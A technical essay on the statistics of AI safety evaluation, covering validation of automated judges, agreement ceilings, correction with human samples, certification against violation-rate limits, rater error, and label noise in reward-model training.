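*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for comparing an automated judge with people. The test requires several people to label the same items.

1. Set one person aside. For each item, see whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining people.
2. Find the share of items on which the person does at least as well as the model, and the share on which the model does at least as well as the person. Subtract the second from the first.
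3. Test whether the difference is reliably smaller than a margin $\varepsilon$, which allows for the fact that the model is cheaper. With fewer than 30 items, a rank-based test replaces the usual t-test.
4. Repeat for every person. If the model passes against at least half of them, the test supports using it as a replacement.

The number of items needed depends on the margin. Suppose the margin $\varepsilon$ is 0.10 and the model is as good as the person, with each doing better on 18 per cent of items and the two tying on the rest. With 100 items, the model passes against that person only about half the time. It needs about 220 items for an 80 per cent chance of passing.

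*AltRA-Test* adapts the idea to projects where different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and at least three human labels for each, replaces one label with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if the test can rule out a rise of more than 10 per cent in disagreement (one minus alpha). About 100 items were often enough. Across 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, 35.3 per cent passed. The figure rose to 47.3 per cent when each model used its best of five prompting methods, though choosing the best of five also makes passing by chance more likely.

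The default margin is looser when people disagree more. It allows alpha to fall from 0.90 to 0.89 after the replacement, or from 0.40 to 0.34. The test's designers recommend using it only where human alpha is at least 0.20. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the human raters, so both show only whether swapping in the model would make the panel noticeably less consistent.

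### How expert disagreement limits a judge's score

Evaluators often report an automated judge's rate of agreement with human labels. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) show why it can be unfair to compare that figure with 100 per cent. They tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs, and revised them.

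At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, a researcher from the other pair agreed with the label 68 per cent of the time when the person supplying it was strongly confident. For the final benchmark of 92 comparisons, the team also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals' scores, and estimated agreement at 77 per cent. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time.

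The human figure of 77 per cent is not the highest score a judge could get. Suppose every researcher picks the majority's favourite with the same probability $p$. Two researchers then agree with probability $a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and a judge that always picks the majority's favourite matches one researcher's label with probability

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

| Labels | Two researchers agree | Best possible judge agrees |
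|---|---|---|
| First scores, any confidence | 53% | 62% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 80% |
| Final benchmark | 77% | 87% |

Even a judge that perfectly predicted the majority's preference would have looked mediocre if the first scores had been used as labels. The 87 per cent limit is based on the assumption that all comparisons are equally hard. If researchers were unanimous on some and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 77 per cent. It could also be higher than 87 per cent, because the labels come from strongly confident researchers, while the people checking them could have any level of confidence.

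Noise in the labels explains little of Fable 5's shortfall. Under the equal-difficulty assumption, its score of 60 per cent means that it picked the majority's favourite about 64 per cent of the time. The uncertainty from having only 92 comparisons is larger than this difference, at roughly ten percentage points either way.

The human ratings also exposed an error that the models shared. Despite instructions not to, the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 comparisons where both proposals answered the same question, a gain of only about three comparisons per model. Agreement among the models would not have revealed this error.

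Baig and colleagues report that one person supplied about 40 per cent of the final labels, so a judge's score could depend heavily on how well it matched that person's taste. Misread proposals caused 17 per cent of the disagreements, and discussion can clear these up. Discussion is less likely to resolve the 23 per cent that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave.

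### Correcting a large automated sample with a small human one

An evaluator who only wants a model's average doesn't need a judge that is right about every response. She can measure the judge's average error on a small random sample and subtract it. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this approach in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. If the judge scores $N$ responses and people rate another $n$ from the same source, which the judge also scores, the estimate is

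$$\hat\theta = \bar{J}_N + \left(\bar{H}_n - \bar{J}_n\right)$$

where $\bar J$ is the judge's average and $\bar H$ the people's. A judge that is too lenient raises $\bar{J}_N$ and $\bar{J}_n$ equally, so its leniency cancels on average, as does any error it shares with other judges. The variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2_J}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{H-J}}{n}$$

The judge helps if the difference between its score and a person's varies less than the person's score does.

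Suppose people flag 6 per cent of responses as unsafe, the judge flags 5 per cent, and both flag the same 4 per cent. The variance of a human label is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, so an evaluator using only human ratings would need 564 of them for a standard error of one percentage point. The judge and a person disagree on 3 per cent of responses, so the variance of the difference between their labels is 0.03 − 0.01² = 0.0299. With 10,000 automated ratings, the evaluator needs 314 human ratings for the same standard error. Giving the judge's scores the weight that minimizes the variance, instead of full weight, lowers this to 284.

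Those 314 ratings would include only about six harms the judge missed and three false alarms. The correction depends on these nine cases, so the usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors is approximate.

With the best weight and a very large automated sample, the human ratings needed fall by a factor of $1 - r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge and one human rating:

| Correlation, $r$ | Human ratings that do the work of 1,000 without a judge |
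|---|---|
| 0.30 | 910 |
| 0.49 | 760 |
| 0.70 | 510 |
| 0.90 | 190 |

The judge in the mental-health audit, with a correlation of 0.49, would save about a quarter of the human ratings. Even a judge that matched the doctors' consensus exactly could save only 41 per cent, because its correlation with one doctor's ratings would be √0.41, or about 0.64. The saving was smaller in the depression study, where adding AI ratings to the labels for 40 participants narrowed the interval for the share of people with depression from about 27 percentage points to 25.

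One rating per response is usually best, as it is when comparing two models' averages. With the audit's figures, one rating on each of 500 responses gives about 18 per cent less error variance than two ratings on each of 250.

A small rater pool also adds error that a better judge cannot remove. If people's flagging rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points and five people supply all 314 ratings, differences in strictness add 1.3 points of standard error, more than the one point the evaluator had planned for. With 50 people, they add 0.4 points.

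## Certifying a model against a safety threshold

To certify a model, an evaluator compares its violation rate (the share of its responses that break the safety rules) with a fixed limit. The relevant error is absolute error, because there is no second model's score to cancel out the panel's strictness.

### A coefficient for pass marks

The dependability coefficient Φ takes no account of where the limit lies. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives a version that does:

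$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2_m + (\mu-\lambda)^2}{\sigma^2_m + (\mu-\lambda)^2 + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the limit, $\mu$ the average violation rate of the models, $\sigma^2_m$ the variance between models and $\sigma^2_\Delta$ the absolute error variance. If the evaluation were run twice with fresh raters and prompts, each model would have two distances from the limit. Their product is large when both runs put the model far from the limit on the same side. Φ(λ) is the average product divided by its maximum, which it would reach if the two runs always agreed.

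Suppose a group of models has an average rate of 4 per cent, the true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the absolute standard error is 1.26 points. The overall dependability, Φ, is 0.38. Dependability at the limit, Φ(λ), is 0.56 for a limit of 5 per cent and 0.96 for a limit of 10 per cent, even though the ratings are the same. *Using Generalizability Theory to Estimate the Dependability of Individual Cut Scores* (2025) illustrates with a personality questionnaire that dependability at a cut score can exceed overall dependability. It can never be lower under the formula, because $(\mu-\lambda)^2$ is never negative.

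A high Φ(λ) can therefore result simply from most models being far from the limit, and it offers little protection against misclassifying a model close to it. With the limit at 10 per cent and a coefficient of 0.96, a model with a true rate of 10.5 per cent would still pass about a third of the time.

Brennan also describes Michael Kane's error-tolerance ratio, which divides the standard error by the size of the difference that matters. In his blood pressure example, with a cut-off of 120, a single systolic reading has a ratio of 0.41 in a laboratory and 1.33 at home, so the error in the home reading is larger than the typical distance from the cut-off. A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.80. Unlike the coefficients, the ratio can be calculated for a single model, provided the evaluator chooses the tolerance herself.

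### Why coefficients fall near the ceiling

Both Φ and Φ(λ) need a variance between models, which an evaluator with only one model doesn't have. Even with many models, that variance almost disappears when they are all safe. For example, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reliability of 0.60 for a safety dimension rated by five AI models. At that reliability, the variance between the rated models was 1.5 times the error variance. If the models' true scores had been twice as spread out, the same raters would have had a reliability of 0.86.

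The researchers' other results give some support to their explanation that scores were too close to the maximum. On this dimension, four judges' scores correlated with the main judge's at only 0.33 to 0.52. But when the main judge and one other scored 74 emotional-support conversations between real people, their safety scores correlated at 0.83. The human conversations probably varied more in quality, which would raise the correlation.

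Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem for a single strong model. On the log-odds scale, an item that the model passes with probability $p$ contributes information of $p(1-p)$ about its ability. An item it passes 99 per cent of the time therefore contributes about a twenty-fifth as much as one it passes half the time, which makes very safe models hard to rank. They are easy to certify if the ratings are accurate, because the sampling error of a violation rate, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, shrinks as the rate approaches zero. With 1,000 responses, it is 1.6 percentage points at a violation rate of 50 per cent and 0.3 points at 1 per cent.

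*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of a composite safety index for models running inside different scaffolds, the software that organises how a model works through a task. With five models, the generalizability coefficient was 0.25 (interval 0 to 0.88). Extending the design to eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise it only to 0.51. The paper concludes that the index should not be used in deployment decisions.

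That conclusion is right, mainly because models that did well on one benchmark often did badly on another. This interaction made up 59 per cent of the variance. A separate limit for each benchmark would keep a good score on one from hiding a bad score on another. The low coefficient is a weaker reason, because the estimates imply a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, which might be tolerable for a model 15 points clear of a limit.

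### The standard error of one model's violation rate

Suppose a model answers $N$ prompts, each response gets $K$ yes/no ratings, and a pool of $R$ people shares the work evenly. The violation rate is the average of all $NK$ labels. Its error variance is the rating error given earlier for a model's average, plus a term for the choice of prompts:

$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{NK}$$

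As an example, the variance components might be 0.02 for responses, 0.0004 for rater leniency and 0.02 for the remainder. They add up to 0.0404, the variance of yes/no labels when raters flag about 4.2 per cent of responses. The leniency component means that raters' flagging rates typically differ from the average by two percentage points.

| Responses | People | Ratings | Error variance due to leniency | Standard error |
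|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 83% | 1.26 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3,000 | 23% | 0.59 points |
| 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 98% | 1.17 points |

Dividing the same 3,000 ratings among 50 people instead of three halves the standard error, while collecting ten times as many ratings from the original three barely changes it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar argument about benchmarks with AI judges, and calls it "futile" to run more items to reduce the error that comes from the judges.

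If the certificate covers only the 1,000 prompts in the test, prompts are a fixed facet and the first term drops out, so the standard error with 50 people falls to 0.38 points. NIST calls performance on such a fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on similar questions in general "generalized accuracy". A certificate for public use must cover generalized accuracy, because users will write their own prompts.

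### When violations are rare

The standard error measures how much the rate would vary between panels. It doesn't include the false alarms and misses of typical raters, which can be much larger than the rate itself when violations are rare. Suppose 0.5 per cent of a model's responses are unsafe, and a rater catches 90 per cent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe ones. One rater reports a rate of

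$$0.005 \times 0.90 + 0.995 \times 0.02 = 0.0244$$

or about 2.4 per cent, nearly five times the true rate. More than four in five of the flags are false alarms.

If three raters make independent errors, a majority catches 97.2 per cent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 0.12 per cent of safe ones, so the reported rate is 0.6 per cent. But raters often share errors. Suppose half of each rater's false alarms come from the same 1 per cent of safe responses, such as medical advice that looks alarming to anyone without medical training. The majority then reports about 1.5 per cent, three times the true rate, and a panel of 101 would report the same. Shared misses lower the reported rate. If every rater overlooks the same tenth of unsafe responses, the majority's detection rate stays at 90 per cent.

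An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for them. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $q$ the reported rate, then $q = d\pi + f(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the true rate. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

For the single rater, (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) gives the true rate of 0.5 per cent. With majority verdicts, $d$ and $f$ must be the majority's error rates. An evaluator should measure these directly on items with known answers, because calculating them from individual raters' error rates assumes that raters make errors independently.

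The correction is unreliable when $f$ is larger than $\pi$. A false-alarm rate estimated at 2 per cent from 1,000 known-safe responses has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. This produces a standard error of 0.50 points in the corrected rate, which is as large as the rate itself. The correction also assumes that raters make errors at the same rates on the model's responses as on the known-answer items. If they catch 90 per cent of the blatant harms in the calibration set but only 60 per cent of the subtle ones the model produces, a true rate of 1 per cent will be estimated as 0.66 per cent.

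Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a certification test. They assume that the model is unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise, and they correct the limit instead of the reported rate. They designed the test for automated judges, but it works for any rater whose error rates an evaluator can estimate from trusted labels. With $n$ rated responses, and $m_1$ unsafe and $m_0$ safe responses in the trusted set, the model passes if the reported rate is below

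$$c = \lambda' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\lambda'(1-\lambda')}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2 d(1-d)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}}, \qquad \lambda' = f + (d-f)\lambda$$

The three terms under the root account for uncertainty in the reported rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The factor of 1.645 keeps the chance of certifying a model whose true rate is exactly at the limit to about 5 per cent.

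With a limit of 1 per cent, 10,000 rated responses, a trusted set of 10 unsafe and 990 safe responses, and the error rates above, $\lambda'$ is 2.88 per cent and the cut-off $c$ is 2.09 per cent. A perfectly harmless model would fail about four times in ten, because raters would flag 2 per cent of its responses. Most of the gap between $\lambda'$ and $c$ comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate. Increasing the number of trusted safe responses to 10,000 raises the cut-off to 2.5 per cent, and the harmless model then almost always passes.

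Feng and colleagues' main illustration uses a much looser limit, a failure rate of 25 per cent. They also acknowledge that prediction-powered inference, which corrects the average without modelling the judge's errors, often detects safe models more reliably. Their method has the advantage of showing which of the judge's error rates is causing the problem.

### When raters find no violations

A model that produces no violations in $N$ responses may still have a violation rate above zero. If that rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/N$, so 1,000 clean responses are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 per cent. If raters catch only a share $d$ of violations, the limit becomes $3/(dN)$.

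*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) applies this reasoning to transcripts of AI agents. If reviewers miss half of all violations, 119 clean transcripts are needed to rule out a rate of 5 per cent. For a rate of 2.5 per cent, the paper gives 199, but the same formula gives 239; 199 is the number for 3 per cent. The calculation also assumes that someone checks whether each flag is a real violation, because if false alarms counted, a long enough test would find violations in any model.

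### A rule with two risks

Requiring no failures protects the public from bad models but also rejects many good ones. A better rule sets in advance both the chance of certifying a model at the limit and the chance of rejecting one comfortably below it. The designs below all have a limit of 1 per cent, certify a model exactly at that limit about 5 per cent of the time, and assume that the labels are correct.

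| Responses | Most violations allowed | Chance of rejecting a model at 0.1% | Chance of rejecting a model at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 26% | 78% |
| 475 | 1 | 8% | 69% |
| 2,550 | 17 | almost 0% | 10% |

The number of responses needed rises sharply as the model's expected rate approaches the limit. A developer needs 475 responses if the expected rate is 0.1 per cent, and over five times as many if it is 0.5 per cent.

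When rater error matters too, the evaluator can work from the standard error. If $\pi_1$ is the rate at which a model deserves to pass, holding the two risks to 5 and 10 per cent requires

$$\text{standard error} \le \frac{\lambda - \pi_1}{1.645 + 1.282}$$

Suppose the limit is 5 per cent of responses flagged by typical raters, and a model at 3 per cent should pass. The standard error must then be no more than 0.68 points. With the earlier variance components, 1,000 responses and three ratings per response, achieving this requires a pool of 20 raters. If the same three raters rated every response, the evaluation would reject the 3 per cent model about half the time. The maximum standard error is 0.34 of the 2-point margin between the model and the limit. This error-tolerance ratio corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.90, so the conventional 0.80 is too low for these risks.

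### Sending doubtful responses to more raters

Most responses from a safe model are easy to judge, so giving each one three ratings wastes money. The table compares four designs for 10,000 responses, 50 of them unsafe, assuming the same error rates and independent errors.

| Design | Ratings | Unsafe responses caught | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 10,000 | 45 | 199 | 2.4% |
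| Three raters, majority | 30,000 | 49 | 12 | 0.6% |
| Two raters, with a third if they disagree | 20,400 | 49 | 12 | 0.6% |
| One rater, with two more if the first flags it | 10,500 | 45 | 8 | 0.5% |

Calling a third rater only to settle disagreements gives the same verdicts as a full majority vote with about two-thirds of the ratings. The last design roughly halves that number, and its reported rate is almost exactly right, but only because misses and false alarms happen to cancel. No one rechecks a response that the first rater passed, so if that rater caught only half the unsafe responses, the reported rate would fall to about 0.3 per cent and the model would look safer. An evaluator who uses this design should plant some known violations to measure how many the first rater catches.

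An evaluator can add raters when the model's overall result is close to the limit, but the rule for doing so has to be set before the evaluation starts. A team that adds raters only after a failure gives the model a second chance to pass by luck. If the plan allows two attempts, testing each at a 2.5 per cent risk of wrongly certifying the model keeps the total risk at or below 5 per cent.

### What certificates and benchmarks disclose

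Published schemes set precise limits for models but are much less precise about raters. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It requires a manual check of at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of 31 types of risk. The test method does not specify how many people judge each answer or how closely they must agree. The standard is stricter about labels for safety training and requires a second person to approve each one.

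The standard also applies the 90 per cent limit to the sample with no margin for error. A model with a true violation rate of 11 per cent would pass the manual check about 17 per cent of the time purely because of which questions were sampled. If one person did all the checking, and people's flagging rates had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the model would pass about 38 per cent of the time.

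*AILuminate* (2025) introduced the safety benchmark that Messing later analysed. Three people labelled each response in the data used to train the benchmark's automated evaluator, and the majority decided the label. The paper warns that a model's error band can span several grades, and it lists more human ratings per response among the improvements needed.

The benchmark's top grade requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1 per cent. Even with perfect labels, it takes about 3,000 responses without a violation to show that a model meets this threshold. If the evaluator had a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent, even a harmless model would normally be denied the grade. The other grades compare a model with a reference system. The paper argues that this largely cancels the evaluator's bias, but a ratio cancels only the effect of misses, not that of false alarms. For example, a model with a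 violation rate of 0.5 per cent has a quarter of the violations of a reference at 2 per cent, which earns "Very Good". With the error rates used above, the reported rates would be 2.4 and 3.8 per cent, and the model would drop to "Good".

MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, announced an assurance programme in February 2026 that will turn results into a risk label for non-specialists. The announcement (MLCommons, 2026) gives no rater numbers or reliability figures. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 78 out of 100 overall and 92.15 for resisting historical revisionism, though the two decimal places mean little without a standard error.

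Some research benchmarks disclose more. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people judged each of 20 responses per language setting, and 72.6 per cent of their judgements matched the benchmark's AI-generated labels. That figure combines misses with false alarms, so an evaluator could not use it to correct a violation rate. It also does not show how often the raters agreed with each other.

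Nearly all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks remains sparse, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Developers' safety summaries tend to compare models with their predecessors. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, and Anthropic says Sonnet 5 performs comparably to Sonnet 4.6. A buyer with a fixed limit on the violation rate would also need the rate itself, its standard error, the number of raters and their error rates.

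## Deciding whether labels are too noisy for training

Training can succeed with labels that would be far too unreliable to certify a model, because a model learns from patterns across thousands of examples. Raters' random errors mostly average out across those examples, but the model learns the errors they repeat.

### From ratings to a training signal

To predict which response a person would choose, a reward model gives each one a score. A developer fits it to raters' choices by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

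$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other response and $r$ the score. The model calculates the probability that a rater prefers the first of two responses as $\sigma$ of the gap between their scores. If raters choose the first response 80 per cent of the time, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. A safety classifier similarly estimates the probability that a rater would call a single response unsafe.

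Suppose these raters also click the wrong button in one comparison out of ten. They then choose the better response 74 per cent of the time, so the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.05, but the better response still scores higher. More examples increase the model's confidence in that order. Now suppose raters prefer a refusal to a safe, useful answer in 80 per cent of comparisons about medicines, because the answers sound alarming. The model learns to favour refusals about medicines, and more examples of the same kind increase its confidence in that incorrect order.

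A rater's leniency can add random noise to labels or bias them systematically. It cancels out in preference labels because the same rater judges both responses. In safe/unsafe labels, a strict rater who gets a random mix of topics adds noise and slightly raises the overall flagging rate. But if she labels every response about lock-picking, the classifier will learn that lock-picking is unsafe. Assigning responses to raters at random prevents this and takes almost no extra effort.

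### What 73 per cent agreement implies

If raters make independent errors at the same rate and two raters agree 73 per cent of the time, each is right about 84 per cent of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. The majority of three such raters is right with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, where $p$ is the probability that each rater is right. Here that is about 93 per cent.

As a rough rule, a label that is right with probability $p$ is worth $(2p-1)^2$ of a perfect label for training. This equals $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the rate at which two raters agree, so that rate gives the number of labels needed to do the work of one perfect label:

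| Two raters agree | Each is right | Majority of three is right | Labels that do the work of one perfect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 67% | 75% | 8.3 |
| 63% | 75% | 85% | 3.8 |
| 73% | 84% | 93% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 1.25 |

These figures hold only if all the comparisons are equally hard. Suppose instead that 46 per cent of pairs are obvious and raters guess at random on the rest. Two raters still agree 73 per cent of the time, but each is right only 73 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of three raters is no more accurate.

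Four ratings per pair can help distinguish a set in which all pairs are equally hard from one in which raters choose at random on the hard pairs. The ratings split two against two on 11 per cent of pairs in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. Three ratings per pair cannot distinguish the cases, because with two options the agreement rate determines the share of unanimous verdicts.

Real comparisons vary in difficulty. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on strong preferences, because people changed their slight preferences more often than their strong ones.

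### One label on many examples or several on fewer

Crowdsourcing researchers have studied whether to collect several labels per example or to label more examples once each. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) summarises the earlier work. Sheng and colleagues found in 2008 that the choice depends on the cost of a new example relative to the cost of a label. Ipeirotis and colleagues found in 2014 that repeated labels help only when workers' accuracy is below a threshold, and Lin and colleagues added that the classifier's flexibility also matters. Khetan and colleagues proved that, for their own training method, labelling many examples once each is better when workers are accurate enough, and their experiments with images supported this result.

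The rough rule above gives a similar answer. A single label that is right 84 per cent of the time is worth 0.46 of a perfect one, and a majority of three is worth 0.74. Labelling three examples once each is therefore worth 1.38 in total, which is much better than labelling one example three times if examples are free. If producing an example costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a rating, three labels per example are better value. For raters who are right only 65 per cent of the time, the threshold is 0.8 times the cost of a rating.

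Majority voting accounts for part of the weakness of repeated labels. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on the majority label with training on all $m$ labels. In the paper's idealised model, the classifier's error variance falls in proportion to $1/m$ with all the labels but only $1/\sqrt{m}$ with the majority. If all the labels are used, nine on each of 1,000 examples are about as good as one on each of 9,000, but training on the majority of each nine roughly triples the error variance. The majority is safer when the statistical model of rater error is wrong, because the classifier keeps improving as labels are added, while training on all the labels may not give the same improvement.

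Collecting repeated labels is also more worthwhile when there are few new examples left to label. *ActiveLab* (2023) started with 500 labelled examples and a pool of 1,500 others, and found that relabelling "appears vital" when more than 20 per cent of labels were wrong.

With a large budget, buying better labels can help more than buying a larger number of them. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), language models learned yes/no tasks from good labels at $1 each and weak ones at $0.10. It was best to buy only weak labels with budgets up to $64, a mixture with a few hundred dollars, and only good labels with more than $1,024. About a thousand good labels were enough to train the model almost fully on these tasks, so extra examples helped little. Learning a broad definition of harm probably takes far more good labels.

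*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found something similar at a much larger scale. Adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a starting set hardly improved a reward model, yet 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Independent errors alone probably don't explain this, since they should average out over 12 million pairs. It is more likely that the errors were consistent or that the pairs added no new information. Curation involved both selecting pairs and checking labels, so the comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

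### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured the effect of random errors by training reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of its 160,800 training labels. HH-RLHF is a dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses that Anthropic released in 2022. The reward models came in two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, both small by current standards. The table shows how often the smaller model chose differently on test pairs than the same model trained on the original labels.

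| Labels reversed | Choices that changed |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |
| The 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps | 23% |
| The 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps | 40% |

Reversing 10 per cent of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Since 11 per cent of the model's choices changed, about 6 per cent must have gone from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right, so most changes were probably on close pairs. Reversing 30 per cent of labels still left accuracy above 61 per cent. However, the model relied more on superficial features, and the correlation between response length and score rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

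Wu puts more weight on the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. This gap halved when 16 per cent of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger. But the gap should shrink even in a model that correctly learns how often raters choose each response, because reversing a share $s$ of labels multiplies the gap for a close pair by about $1 - 2s$. Reversing 25 per cent of labels would halve such a model's gaps. The order of the scores matters more than the size of the gaps when a developer uses the model to pick the best of several responses.

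Wu also tested how well reward models trained on partly reversed labels could choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained on the original labels graded the choices. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were reversed and vanished at 50 per cent. Even then, the faulty reward model's own scores for its choices rose with the number of responses, because the highest score tends to rise as more responses are scored, even if the scores are random. A developer therefore cannot use rising scores to tell whether the labels are good.

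The last row of the table tests the effect of consistent error. Wu reversed the labels on all the close pairs, whereas raters who guess get about half of them wrong. Reversing all the close pairs did twice as much damage as reversing the same number of pairs at random.

Moderate random noise also did limited harm in other experiments. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25 per cent of labels with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3 to 80.4 per cent. About half of the random labels would have been correct by chance. Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7 to 74.3 per cent in the worst case short of entirely random labels, so the model made two and a half times as many errors, although the paper describes safety accuracy as staying high under heavy noise.

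Some developers train the language model directly on preferences, without a reward model, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that models trained this way lost accuracy sharply as the share of reversed labels rose, while those trained with methods designed for noisy labels lost less. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a reward model flagged as wrong, which were 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 per cent of those in a dataset of summaries. Models trained with DPO on the altered labels won more comparisons against the starting model than those trained on the originals. Some existing labels are therefore bad enough to harm training, even though reward models tolerate a good deal of noise.

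### Estimates of noise in existing datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab software to estimate the share of labels that are wrong in common datasets. The estimates range from 1.4 per cent for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset labelled by people and AI, to 48 per cent for a dataset drawn from online forums. The estimate for HH-RLHF is 39 per cent.

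The high estimates of label noise are probably too high. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, but Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, exactly twice as many, so they apparently judged each response alone as "chosen" or "rejected". A mediocre response may have been correctly chosen over a terrible one, and nobody could predict that label without seeing the other response.

The low figures may be underestimates. Software that flags labels by comparing them with a model's predictions tends to miss consistent errors, because the model has learned to predict them.

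### Why test labels need more raters

Wrong labels in a test set cap a reward model's measured accuracy, just as they cap an automated judge's. If the reward model is right with probability $A$, the test label is right with probability $t$, and their errors are independent, then the model and the label agree with probability $tA + (1-t)(1-A)$. The table uses raters who are each right 84 per cent of the time.

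| Test label | Model that is right 90% of the time | Model that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| Majority of three | 84.5% | 88.8% |
| Majority of five | 87.4% | 92.1% |

With one rater per test pair, a model that makes half as many mistakes as another looks only 3.4 points better. A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, but a test with equally noisy labels would hide this, so it makes sense to assign more raters to each test pair than to each training pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) does this with a dataset that has four ratings per pair, training on one and testing against the majority.

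Extra raters are needed to measure a model's accuracy or check whether it reaches a required level. But labeling more test items once each is the best way to find out which of two models is more accurate, as Dorner and Hardt proved for yes/no classifiers.

Developers can also misjudge how well a model could score against noisy labels. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, and two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. The paper treats this rate as the practical limit for a model and concludes that its model, which scored 65.7 per cent, has little room for improvement. But as with the research proposals in *TASTE*, the agreement rate is the limit only if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. If all pairs were equally hard, a perfect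 model would match the majority of three experts 92 per cent of the time, so the paper's model could be anywhere from 6 to 26 percentage points below the limit.

### Soft labels, rater models and filters

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each option, so a response that three in ten people flag gets a label of 0.3 instead of the majority label, "safe". In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on the votes in CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures. Soft labels gave slightly higher accuracy than majority labels (86.9 against 85.7 per cent) and much better calibrated probabilities (an average calibration error of 1.9 percentage points against 7.0).

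When each picture had only five to 50 votes, showing the model one vote at a time worked better than soft labels, perhaps because five votes give a poor estimate of how opinion splits. Both methods have the same average target. Having only one label per example is therefore less of a problem than it might seem, because the model can learn how opinion splits from similar examples. However, classifying pictures of cats and lorries is very different from rating harm, and the differences at low vote counts come from only five training runs.

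Soft labels still average over different kinds of raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a group of reward models on the fractions of raters who preferred each response, which keeps some of the disagreement in the trained system.

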